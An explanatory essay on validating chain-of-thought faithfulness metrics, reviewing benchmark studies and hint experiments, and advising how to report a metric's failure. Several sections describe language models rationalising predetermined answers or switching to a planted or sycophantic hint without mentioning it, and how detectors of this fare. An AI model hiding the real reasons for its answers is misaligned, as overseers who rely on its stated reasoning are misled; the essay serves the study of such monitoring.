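Shen and colleagues accept that a model's internal reasoning cannot be observed, so they asked their two annotators to look for visible signs of two problems. In post-hoc reasoning, the chain justifies an answer the model had already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps do not properly connect to the question or the answer. The most common signs were skipping a necessary step (24% of cases) and explaining only the chosen option (20%).

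These signs are features of the text and may not reveal how the model reached its answer. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, and correctly concluded that it did not stand for anything. The annotators labelled this chain unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, although a reversal is hard to find in the published steps.

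The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But they had already discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve, so these figures do not show how often two people would agree independently.

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods on four models and four subjects. A prompted judge had the highest F1 in 15 of the 16 combinations. But the published judge prompt describes the same two problems that the annotators looked for. This shared labelling rule gives a judge an advantage over metrics that measure how the answer responds to changes in the chain of thought.

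### The step-removal metric

FaithCoT-Bench comes with scores from a metric that removes one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes. For a chain with T steps and a final answer a, the score is

score = (1/T) × Σ | P(a | full chain) − P(a | chain without step i) |.

Suppose the answer's probability is 0.90 with all four steps, and 0.88, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.85 when each step is removed in turn. The changes are 0.02, 0, 0.40 and 0.05, and the score is their average, about 0.12. A higher score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning, because the answer depends more on the stated steps.

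Angdembay and colleagues compared this metric with the human labels. They also tested a control that labels a chain unfaithful whenever the answer is wrong, and a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini. They gave the judge the question and the chain but not the correct answer.

| Method | Chains | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal | 633 | 0.349 |
| Wrong answer counts as unfaithful | 633 | 0.696 |
| Prompted judge | 1,303 | 0.782 |

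The step-removal metric did worse than chance (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389) because it tended to score unfaithful chains higher than faithful ones. The comparison covers only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because the release has no step-removal scores for the other two models. The judge graded chains from all four models, but it scored almost as well (0.771) on the 633 chains in this comparison.

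The control marks a chain as unfaithful when its answer is wrong. It cannot serve as a detector because it requires knowing the correct answer, but it shows how closely the human labels follow correctness. In the full release, 233 of the 340 chains labeled unfaithful (69%) led to wrong answers, and 682 of the 963 labeled faithful (71%) led to correct ones. For a yes-or-no method, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so the control's AUROC is the average of these two percentages, or 0.70.

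Even with its direction reversed, the step-removal metric scored only 0.651, and none of the other metrics clearly beat the control. The judge beat it by 0.079 on the full set (95% interval 0.043 to 0.117). But the judge's instructions defined unfaithfulness in terms close to the annotators', such as rationalising a predetermined answer or giving steps that do not support the conclusion. A second judge, asked only how convincing each chain is, would be a useful control. If it scored nearly as well, the labels would mostly reflect plausibility.

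### Separating correct and wrong answers

An overall AUROC mixes several kinds of comparison. In about 47% of the pairs used to compute it for the 633 chains, the unfaithful chain led to a wrong answer and the faithful chain led to a correct one. A metric can rank these pairs correctly by detecting errors or difficult questions, without detecting unfaithfulness. Angdembay and colleagues therefore scored each method separately on wrong and correct answers.

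| Method | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, as intended | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Answer instability, reversed | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Total number of steps | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Prompted judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

Answer instability measures how much the model's preferred answer shifts as it reads more of the reasoning chain. The researchers had expected instability to indicate faithful reasoning, but after seeing the labels they treated it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They used an entailment model to count unsupported steps, which do not follow from the question and the earlier steps.

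None of the metrics was detectably above chance on wrong answers, although the 270 chains in that group are too few to rule out a modest effect. On correct answers, the entailment metric did no better than counting steps. When Angdembay and colleagues divided the number of unsupported steps by the total number of steps, the score was at chance in both groups, so the metric had mainly been measuring length.

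The judge worked in both groups, but less well on wrong answers. Its score there partly reflects differences between the four models, since it was 0.679 for all their chains together but between 0.60 and 0.66 for each model's chains separately.

A developer who reported only the overall AUROC would miss these differences. Reporting the two groups separately takes no extra work when the benchmark includes correct answers, and it prevents a metric from scoring well just because it detects mistakes.

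### Why the metric might point the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the step-removal metric measures how much the answer depends on the text, and that this differs from faithfulness. A model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its chain gets a low score, while a rationalisation built around a predetermined answer may get a high score because it no longer leads to that answer once a step is removed.

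The average scores support the first half of this explanation better than the second.

| Chain | Average step-removal score |
|---|---|
| Faithful, correct answer | 0.230 |
| Faithful, wrong answer | 0.371 |
| Unfaithful, wrong answer | 0.397 |
| Unfaithful, correct answer | 0.405 |

Only the faithful chains with correct answers score much lower than the rest. If rationalisations were especially fragile, unfaithful chains should also score well above faithful ones when the answer is wrong, but the difference there is small. Question difficulty could also explain this pattern. A model is likely to be confident on easy questions, and its answer will then barely change whichever step is removed. Comparing chains from questions on which the model was equally confident before reasoning would help to separate the two explanations.

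The researchers found the same inversion on chains they had labelled by using planted hints. They asked Llama and Qwen maths questions, and when a model answered wrongly, they asked again with the note "I think the answer is..." followed by the correct answer. If the model switched to that answer without mentioning the note, they kept the chain as an unfaithful example. The faithful examples came from questions the model had answered correctly without the note. On the multiple-choice questions, the step-removal metric had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

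This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the labels and the metric are built in a similar way. The labels separate questions the model solved without help from questions it did not, and the metric's score falls when the model can do without a reasoning step. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the result mainly confirms their explanation and is not fully independent evidence that the metric's scores tend to fall as faithfulness rises.

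The hint may also not have caused every switch. When the researchers asked Llama the same questions again without the hint, it got 59% of them right, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Its answers to only 47 of the 185 hint-labelled questions stayed wrong in two further attempts. A benchmark maker can reduce this noise by asking each question several times with and without the hint, and keeping only the questions where the hint reliably changes the answer.

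### Label codes and versions

The split by correctness depends on what the benchmark's codes mean. FaithCoT-Bench gives each chain a code from 1 to 4 that combines faithfulness with correctness. Its documentation assigned codes 1 and 2 to correct answers and codes 3 and 4 to wrong ones, but the data had them the other way round. Angdembay and colleagues checked the codes against the stored answers and found, for example, that 679 of the 682 chains with code 3 had a correct answer.

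Someone reported the mismatch on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July 2026, and the maintainers corrected the documentation on 27 July. The mismatch did not affect the separate faithful-or-unfaithful label, so overall scores were still valid. But anyone who split the data using the old documentation would have concluded that the metrics fail on correct answers and work on wrong ones.

The labels also changed between versions. In Shen and colleagues' published counts, 204 of 389 unfaithful chains (52%) led to wrong answers, compared with 69% in the release that Angdembay and colleagues used. With the published counts, the wrong-answer control would have an AUROC of about 0.64 instead of 0.70. The earlier labels are not publicly available, so outsiders cannot repeat the other tests on them. A validation on this benchmark should therefore name the exact release it used.

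Neither version shows whether the annotators were judging faithfulness or plausibility. They could probably see whether an answer was correct, which may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning behind wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues reply that the split looks the same when they use the separate faithful-or-unfaithful label. But this label comes from the same annotation project and agrees with the four codes for 95.7% of the chains, so it would have most of the same bias.

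### Testing constructed examples against human labels

Human annotation is slow, and the release contains only 340 unfaithful chains. Researchers can produce many more by telling a model the answer and asking for convincing reasoning that supports it. Angdembay and colleagues tested whether these chains resemble the ones that people label unfaithful.

They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell constructed unfaithful chains from genuine ones, and then applied them to the human-labelled chains. Probes trained on instructed rationalisations worked well on other examples of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.74 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen. The table shows how the probes did on human labels, averaged over all layers.

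| Training examples | Model | Human-labelled, wrong answers | Human-labelled, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed rationalisations | Llama | 0.431 | 0.557 |
| Instructed rationalisations | Qwen | not reported | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced, maths | Llama | 0.616 | 0.555 |
| Hint-induced, maths | Qwen | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only the score of 0.616 was significantly above chance (p = 0.034 after correction for two planned tests). It is modest, but human labels were not much easier to learn from. At its best layer, the hint-trained probe reached 0.694, compared with 0.709 for a probe trained on the human labels. A probe trained on the questions alone did not transfer, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the result.

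The result depended on the source of the hint examples. When they came from logic questions instead of maths, the Llama probe no longer transferred but the Qwen probe did, with an AUROC of 0.553 on wrong answers. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, and they did not correct its p-value of 0.046 for multiple tests. It is also unclear why hint-induced chains, which all end in correct answers, should resemble human-labelled chains that end in wrong ones.

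Instructed rationalisations are easy to produce in large numbers, but a detector trained on them can score highly on a benchmark made the same way without detecting anything that annotators call unfaithful. The detector's failure to transfer to human-labelled examples could also come from the labels, if annotators mostly judged plausibility. Either way, a high score on instructed examples does not show that a detector will agree with people.

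### Editing what the model knows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid human judgement by controlling the facts a model uses. They call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. It works as follows:

1. They choose a question, such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. They edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another copy to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons.
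3. They write an explanation for each copy: "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
4. They give both explanations to the metric, along with the copy that treats her as a researcher. The metric should score the researcher explanation higher.

A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs it orders correctly, with ties counted as half, so random scores would give 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on fact checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives Qwen's result, then Gemma's.

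| Metric | Fact checking | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots (Filler Tokens) | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Cut the explanation short | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrase | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |

The table leaves out the analogies because the edits to capital cities often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing the probabilities the edited model assigned to the two explanations. On the analogies, it assigned the faithful explanation the higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, and they call those results unreliable.

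Filler Tokens was the best metric overall, and the only one significantly above chance on every task for both models. It takes the probability of the answer with the explanation and subtracts the probability with the explanation replaced by dots. The dots preserve only the explanation's length, so the subtracted amount is almost the same for both explanations in a pair. The metric therefore gives the higher score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. A control that used this confidence directly should perform about as well.

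The editing method may also make the faithful explanation easy to recognise. In the main tests, Zaman and Srivastava edited the model by placing the new fact in its prompt. When the inserted fact is that Rihanna is a researcher, the faithful explanation repeats it and the unfaithful one contradicts it. A control that only counted the words an explanation shares with the inserted fact could identify many of the faithful explanations.

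They also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights but not the prompt. The metrics' scores did not differ significantly between the two methods on analogies and counting. They did differ significantly on fact checking, but MEMIT's edits were also much less successful there. So the highest scores in the table come from a setting where a metric could benefit from the repetition.

Zaman and Srivastava also conclude that metrics with continuous scores are better than yes-or-no metrics. For Qwen on fact checking, Filler Tokens scored 0.828 when it measured the change in probability, but 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because both explanations support the same answer and a metric that records only changes of answer will usually give them the same score.

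A good result on these pairs doesn't contradict the step-removal metric's poor result on FaithCoT-Bench. Each pair concerns one question, so difficulty is constant within the pair, while FaithCoT-Bench compares chains written for different questions. A metric can order the two items in each pair well and still rank a mixed collection badly, as with the minimally edited summaries in *BUMP*.

### Different classifiers, different hint labels

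Planting a hint shows whether it changes the model's answer, but someone still has to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much this decision matters. It applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains, taken from cases where 12 open-weight models switched to a hinted wrong answer. A chain counted as faithful if the classifier found that it acknowledged the hint.

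| Classifier | Chains classified as faithful |
|---|---|
| 38 keyword patterns | 74.4% |
| Keyword patterns, then a panel of three language models for the rest | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge | 69.7% |

The keyword figure is doubtful because Young's results by hint type imply an overall rate of about 82% for the keyword patterns, while his results by model imply 74%. If the higher figure is right, the panel added almost nothing, and the main disagreement is between keyword matching and Claude.

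That disagreement was largest for sycophancy hints, in which a person suggests an answer. The keyword-and-panel method classified 97.3% of these chains as faithful, and Claude classified 53.9% as faithful. Among the 2,034 chains, the keyword-and-panel method accepted 883 that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted two that it rejected. For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, the rates were much closer, at 80.6% and 77.7%.

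The classifiers measured different things. A keyword pattern detects any mention of the hint, while Young intended Claude to judge whether the chain presents the hint as a reason for the answer. A chain that says "The professor suggested B, but I will work through it myself" mentions the hint without giving it as a reason.

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the keyword-and-panel method and seventh with Claude as the classifier, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Young's data show that the two methods measure different things, but without human labels they cannot show how accurate either method is. They also do not show that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model, as Young concludes.

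A metric's score on hint-based labels can therefore depend on the classifier that produced them. Labels made by keyword matching, for example, will favour a metric that also searches for references to the hint. Benchmark makers should publish the full classification rule and have people check a sample of its decisions for each type of hint.

### Does an unmentioned hint prove unfaithfulness?

Even a perfect classifier could not settle whether a chain of thought is unfaithful because it omits a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that such a chain may only be incomplete. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so any short written account has to leave something out. They argue that omitting a hint is not enough to prove a chain unfaithful, but they do not claim that all chains are faithful.

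They first applied other metrics to chains that had failed the hint test. By the Filler Tokens metric, more than 20% of these chains were faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one. For Llama 3.2 3B, a method that makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps found at least one step that mattered in half or more of the chains it could test. These results show that the metrics disagree, but not that the hint test is the one that is wrong, since the other metrics need validation too.

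The next argument uses repeated sampling. If n sampled chains switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this figure approached 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual markers, it barely rose for any of the three.

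Zaman and Srivastava interpret the steady rise in faithful@k as a sign that the models knew about the hint but often left it out. But faithful@k can never fall as k grows, whatever the reason for the mentions. If 8 of 64 chains mention the hint, faithful@1 is 0.125 and faithful@16 is 0.91, even though 56 of the chains leave the hint out. The flat results for the hidden hints could just mean that mentions were rare. If one chain in a thousand mentioned the hint, a set of 16 chains would contain a mention less than 2% of the time.

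Their strongest evidence comes from moving chains between prompts. They took a chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that never mentions it, and inserted it into the prompt without the hint. If p(prompt, chain) is the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect is the average of

p(no hint, chain written with hint) − p(no hint, chain written without hint).

With the professor hint, this effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the hint influenced the answer partly through the chain, which was not just a rationalization added afterwards.

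A chain of thought can affect a model's answer without accurately explaining it. A chain that argues persuasively for B will make B more likely, even if the model wrote it only because a professor had suggested B. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* defines leaving out a causally important reason as a form of unfaithfulness. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether faithful reasoning has to include every important cause or only has to describe accurately the causes it mentions.

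The study also shows how hard it is to detect whether a chain mentions the hint. The language model used for this task agreed with the researchers' annotations 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. If these figures come from the same sample, only about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint, and a classifier that labeled every chain "no mention" would have agreed with the annotations 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with the other metrics using only chains that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change.

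A benchmark maker can avoid part of the dispute by labelling these chains "hint not reported" instead of "unfaithful". A metric that does well on such labels has been shown to detect unreported hints, which is useful for monitoring a model. It would need a separate test to show whether it also detects reasoning that misrepresents the model's process.

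## Reporting that an evaluation method failed

Suppose a trained classifier, Metric A, has an AUROC of 0.97 on Benchmark B, whose makers created unfaithful summaries by inserting invented sentences into faithful ones. A second team has new annotators label unedited summaries written by language models until it has 250 faithful and 250 unfaithful ones. Metric A's AUROC on this set is 0.55. The team also runs a text-only control and a prompted judge that other researchers developed.

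| Method | Benchmark B | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Text-only control | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Prompted judge | 0.88 | 0.80 |

These figures are invented, but the team's problem is common. "Metric A failed" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

### Four negative results

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The metric is at chance | An interval for its AUROC that excludes every useful score, in either direction |
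| The metric is no better than a control | An interval for the difference between the two on the same examples |
| The metric fails outside its original benchmark | The original score reproduced, a much lower score elsewhere, and signs that the new labels are sound |
| The benchmark cannot test the metric | A control that scores close to the maximum, unreliable labels, or too few examples |

Benchmark B cannot test Metric A. The text-only control scores 0.96 without access to any source, so even a perfect metric could beat it by only 0.04. This result does not show whether Metric A is good or bad.

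Treating any metric within a fixed distance of the control as a failure is a problem when the control scores close to the maximum. On HaluEval, where the control scored 0.98, the 0.05 rule of Hussain and Kantarcioglu would flag even a perfect detector, because it could score only 0.02 higher. In such cases, the fault should be reported as the benchmark's rather than the metric's.

On the new labels, Metric A beats the control by 0.02. If their scores correlate at 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.07. That interval includes 0.05, so if the team considers a lead of that size important, it can't claim that Metric A is no better than the control.

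The best-supported claim is that Metric A fails outside its original benchmark. To make this claim, the team first has to reproduce the 0.97 with the developers' code, which shows that it is running the metric correctly. It also has to show that the new labels are accurate enough for a working metric to score well on them, since very noisy labels would pull every score towards 0.5.

Label noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Independent label errors multiply every method's margin over chance by the same factor. The prompted judge's measured margin is 0.30, and its true margin can't exceed 0.50, so this factor must be at least 0.6. Metric A's measured margin is 0.05, so its true AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.05/0.6, or about 0.58. This calculation ignores sampling error and assumes that neither method shares the annotators' mistakes.

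### What the interval rules out

For n₁ unfaithful and n₀ faithful examples, a standard formula for the standard error of an AUROC of A is

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) )

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). The table applies it to an AUROC of 0.55 for the team's sample and for a smaller one.

| Examples of each class | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval |
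|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.026 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.44 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.64 |

Both samples rule out an AUROC near 0.97, so even 50 examples of each class would be enough to show that the score collapsed. The larger sample also rules out an AUROC above about 0.60, but the smaller one is consistent with both a score slightly below chance and a score of 0.65, which might be useful.

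Metric A does not differ significantly from chance at the 5% level in either case, and a careless writer would report both as "at chance". But with a small enough sample, almost any weak metric can fail to differ significantly from chance. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that no method significantly exceeded chance on RAGTruth. Leaving aside the higher scores in their results table, the test split they describe would hold about 31 hallucinated and 69 correct responses. A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.62 to be significantly above chance on a set of that size.

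The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but summaries of the same article are not. Angdembay and colleagues checked their intervals by resampling whole groups of examples. Resampling by question barely changed the judge's interval. When they resampled the eight combinations of model and subject, the interval for their wrong-answer control widened from 0.66–0.73 to 0.62–0.75. The team should likewise resample articles instead of individual summaries.

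#### Testing for equivalence to chance

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are inconsistent with an AUROC of 0.5. To argue that a metric is at chance for practical purposes, the team needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data are inconsistent with every AUROC far enough from 0.5 to matter.

1. Before seeing any results, the team sets a margin around 0.5. With a margin of 0.10, the limits are 0.40 and 0.60.
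2. It tests whether the AUROC is above 0.40 and, separately, whether it is below 0.60, each at the 5% level.
3. If both tests succeed, it reports that the metric is equivalent to chance within 0.10.

This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between the limits, which it does with 250 examples of each class but not with 50. The lower limit matters because a metric with an AUROC of 0.30 carries information, even though it tends to rank the two classes in the wrong order.

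The margin should depend on how people would use the metric. Suppose 10% of summaries are unfaithful and editors have time to check 10% of all summaries. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, editors using a metric with an AUROC of 0.60 would find about 17% of the unfaithful summaries. They would find 10% by choosing at random and 38% with an AUROC of 0.80. A team could reasonably decide that 17% is too low to justify running the metric.

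If the team chose the margin after seeing the score of 0.55, it could pick one that gave the result it wanted. With a margin of 0.05, the same data would fail the test because the 90% interval reaches 0.59. The interval also starts slightly above 0.5, so the team can report "equivalent to chance within 0.10" but not "no ability to detect unfaithfulness".

The margin determines how many labels the team needs. A metric that performs exactly at chance has an 80% probability of passing with about 143 examples of each class if the margin is 0.10, or about 570 if the margin is 0.05. With 50 of each and a margin of 0.10, the metric would pass only if its measured AUROC fell within 0.005 of 0.5, which would happen about 6% of the time.

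### What to fix beforehand

Preregistration means writing down a study's hypotheses, design and analysis before carrying it out. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes how researchers enter their plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which time-stamps it, and then follow it as closely as they can. They may change the plan if they report each change and explain why.

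For Metric A, the team could register these decisions:

| Decision | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Direction of the score | A higher score means more suspect, as the developers' documentation states |
| Threshold | The developers' default of 0.5, used only for a secondary result in balanced accuracy |
| Splits | All new summaries are test data, and none of their articles appear in Metric A's training data |
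| Primary comparison | Metric A's AUROC on the new labels, with an equivalence margin of 0.10 |
| Exclusions | Summaries on which the annotators cannot agree, with the number reported |
| Stopping rule | Annotators label summaries in random order until there are 250 of each class, and nobody runs Metric A before then |

van Miltenburg and colleagues include the sample size to prevent optional stopping, where researchers keep collecting data until the results support their hypothesis. Testing at the 5% level after every 100 of 500 examples, for example, raises the risk of a false positive to about 14%. A critic has the opposite temptation, since stopping early leaves a wide interval that is more likely to include 0.5. The equivalence test removes this advantage because a wide interval fails it.

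The team will probably also want to read some of Metric A's mistakes to explain the failure. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand which errors to expect, how to sample the outputs, how many people will judge them, and whether the error categories are fixed. Otherwise, the team could easily pick a few striking mistakes that fit an explanation it already had.

A time stamp does not prove that the plan came before the study. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could register a study after running it, or register several versions. The risk is greatest when the labels already exist, because running a metric on 500 summaries takes minutes. If the team registers its plan before the annotators begin, anyone can compare the registration date with the date annotation started.

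### What to disclose afterwards

The team should report every variant it ran. Reporting only the prompt or setting that hurts a metric most would make the metric look worse than it is, just as reporting only the best one would make it look better. Suppose the team also ran Metric A on one sentence at a time, took the highest suspicion score for each summary, and got an AUROC of 0.58, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.63. The team should report this result even though it had not registered the analysis, because leaving it out would make Metric A look worse than the evidence warrants.

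The report should also include the audit of how the metric and its validation data were built alike, and the control scores on both datasets. Without them, readers would see a fall from 0.97 to 0.55 but wouldn't learn that a method ignoring the source would have scored almost as well on Benchmark B.

If a result comes out reversed, the team should first report the score in the intended direction, so that an AUROC of 0.35 does not appear only as 0.65. Angdembay and colleagues labelled their reversed results as inverted, including the result for the step-removal metric. They chose the new direction once, on the full data, and kept it when they analysed correct and wrong answers separately.

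Finally, the team should publish a file with one row per summary, containing each annotator's verdict, the final label, and the scores from Metric A, the control and the judge. Other researchers can use it to compute a paired interval or find out whether the failures come from a few articles. If copyright prevents sharing the articles, the team can publish their identifiers instead. Angdembay and colleagues also supply a list that links each claim in their paper to the script that produced it. Such a list makes mistakes much easier to trace.

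### A model abstract and limitations paragraph

The abstract for the invented study might read:

> Metric A has a reported AUROC of 0.97 on Benchmark B, where unfaithful summaries contain inserted sentences. We reproduced this score with the developers' code. A classifier without access to the source scored 0.96, so Benchmark B cannot show whether a metric compares a summary with its source. We then tested Metric A on 500 unedited model-written news summaries. Two new annotators judged half of them unfaithful. Metric A's AUROC was 0.55 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.60), equivalent to chance within a margin of 0.10 registered before annotation. A prompted judge scored 0.80 on the same labels. In an unregistered analysis, scoring one sentence at a time raised Metric A's AUROC to 0.58. We conclude that its score on Benchmark B does not carry over to these summaries.

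The limitations paragraph should tell readers how the conclusion might be wrong:

> Our results do not rule out that Metric A can weakly detect unfaithfulness, and the sentence-level analysis suggests that it can. The new data differ from Benchmark B in their source articles, types of error and annotators, so we cannot say which difference caused the drop. We excluded 38 summaries on which the annotators could not agree, and Metric A might do better or worse on these. We tested one version of the metric, on English news only. One of us helped develop a competing metric, which we did not test. Metric A's developers checked our set-up and found no errors, but they consider a margin of 0.10 too wide. We have released all labels and scores.

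Neither text says that Metric A does not work. That would be a claim about every kind of text, and the team tested one.

### Where to publish a failure

#### Preregistration and registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers judge the plan before the study begins. If they accept it and the researchers carry it out, the journal publishes the paper whatever the result. Van Miltenburg and colleagues prefer this to simply time-stamping the plan because a negative result then has the same chance of publication as a positive one.

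They found little use of either practice in language research. Only four papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, mentioned preregistration, and two of those shared a preregistration. They knew of no language-processing journal that offered registered reports. Two years later, *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) noted that workshops on preregistration at two large conferences had apparently not changed practice. The team can still register its plan on a public site but should not expect reviewers to accept the paper because of the plan.

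#### Workshops for negative results

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP has run every year since 2020. Its output is small and has not clearly grown. The ACL Anthology lists 118 papers from the first six editions, with between 15 and 26 in each.

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP invites short papers on subjects that include flawed evaluation metrics, annotation problems, and trivial baselines that do suspiciously well, so both halves of the Metric A study would fit. Its seventh edition is due to take place in Budapest in late October 2026, alongside the EMNLP conference. This year the organisers are asking accepted authors to nominate the work that reported the original positive result, so that the workshop can arrange joint discussions. This would give Metric A's developers a chance to respond in public.

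The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB) workshops cover machine learning more broadly. The call for the 2020 workshop listed unsatisfactory evaluation metrics among its subjects and asked authors to include a critique of their own method. The April 2026 workshop, at ICLR, was about the limits of language models and invited negative results on evaluating them. The next one, at NeurIPS, is scheduled for 11 December 2026 and deals with AI in biology. Because the theme changes, a paper on faithfulness metrics may fit one edition and not the next.

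#### A track for refutations

In *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that critiques of earlier papers are too easy to overlook when they appear in workshops and blogs. They want large conferences to review these critiques in a separate track, let the criticised researchers respond, and link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns. Reviewers would look for rigour, substance, significance and a constructive aim, and would reject critiques that only dispute minor details.

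NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published the proposal in its 2025 track for position papers. In 2026 it opened or widened three routes that cover some of the same ground:

- The main track has a new "Negative Results" type of paper. NeurIPS (2026) warns that the bar for significance and originality is high.
- The Evaluations & Datasets track, formerly Datasets & Benchmarks, accepts negative results based on experiments. NeurIPS lists failures of current benchmarks as an example.
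- The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is an official track for the first time, as an experiment. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes failures to reproduce a result, but the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept the paper first.

The Evaluations & Datasets track suits the Metric A study best because the study's main contribution is an experiment about evaluation. The reproducibility track fits less well because the team did reproduce the 0.97 result. That track is also limited to claims published since 2025, and its papers appear in the journal's proceedings instead of the conference's. A link from the criticised paper to the critique is a central part of the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues, but the track's call for papers includes no commitment to provide one.

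#### Is there a bias against negative results?

Many researchers believe that negative results are hard to publish, but there is little direct evidence. The organisers of the Insights workshop attribute the difficulty to the field's focus on improving benchmark scores. Søgaard and colleagues cite several papers that call publication bias a serious problem in language research, but one of the two speakers in their dialogue points out that nobody knows whether reviewers treat negative results more harshly.

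That speaker also attributes the shortage to the difficulty of showing that a technique doesn't help. A researcher needs only one setting where it helps to show that it can, but would have to try every setting to show that it never does. This is a good reason to distrust sweeping negative claims, but it applies less to a study with a stated population and margin. For example, showing that Metric A's AUROC is below 0.60 on this kind of summary is no harder than showing that it is above 0.90 on Benchmark B.

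Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes. One is a published critique with 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples that it criticizes. This suggests that critiques get less attention, but it does not show that reviewers reject them unfairly. Measuring that would require the results of rejected and unsubmitted studies as well as published ones.

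### Objections

A metric's developers may reply that the critics ran it badly, and sometimes they are right. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a refutation of a method for making image classifiers robust, in which the critics later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Reproducing the original score rules out many such mistakes, but not all. If Metric A expects plain text, it could score 0.97 on Benchmark B and still fail on the new articles only because they contain web formatting. The team should therefore send the developers its code and a few dozen scored examples before publication, and print their reply.

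Søgaard and colleagues raise a different concern, that preregistration will push researchers towards safe hypotheses. Their example is a study of how a multilingual language model transfers knowledge between languages. Its authors found patterns they could hardly have predicted, and a strict plan might have kept them from looking. Researchers might also explore the data first and register only the hypotheses that worked.

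However, exploration and confirmation can be separate steps. The team could explore Metric A's behaviour freely on existing data, notice that its scores seem to change when sentences are inserted, and then preregister a test of that idea on new labels. van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend a similar step when a hypothesis comes from existing data. Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for confirmatory research in areas where a false result could do serious harm, such as medical or legal decision support. Their requirement would cover a faithfulness metric that checks clinical summaries, but probably not one that ranks chatbots on news articles.

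Critics also often have a method of their own to promote, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu did with DRIFT. This gives them a reason to tune their own method carefully and run the others with default settings. The negative result may still be true, and people who build metrics are often best able to find their flaws. But the evidence that an old metric fails should not depend on the new one. It is simpler to leave the new metric for a separate paper, but if critics include it, it needs the same controls, held-out data and independent labels, and they should report how much tuning each method received.

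### Correcting a benchmark

The second team's study identifies a problem that the makers of Benchmark B can correct, even if every label is right. The unfaithful summaries do contain unsupported sentences, but these summaries are too easy to recognise. Relabelling them would not help, so the makers would have to replace them.

A useful correction has several steps:

1. The person who finds the problem checks it against the data themselves and reports it publicly, with code that reproduces it.
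2. The maintainers confirm it and add a warning to the benchmark's page straight away, before they have a fix.
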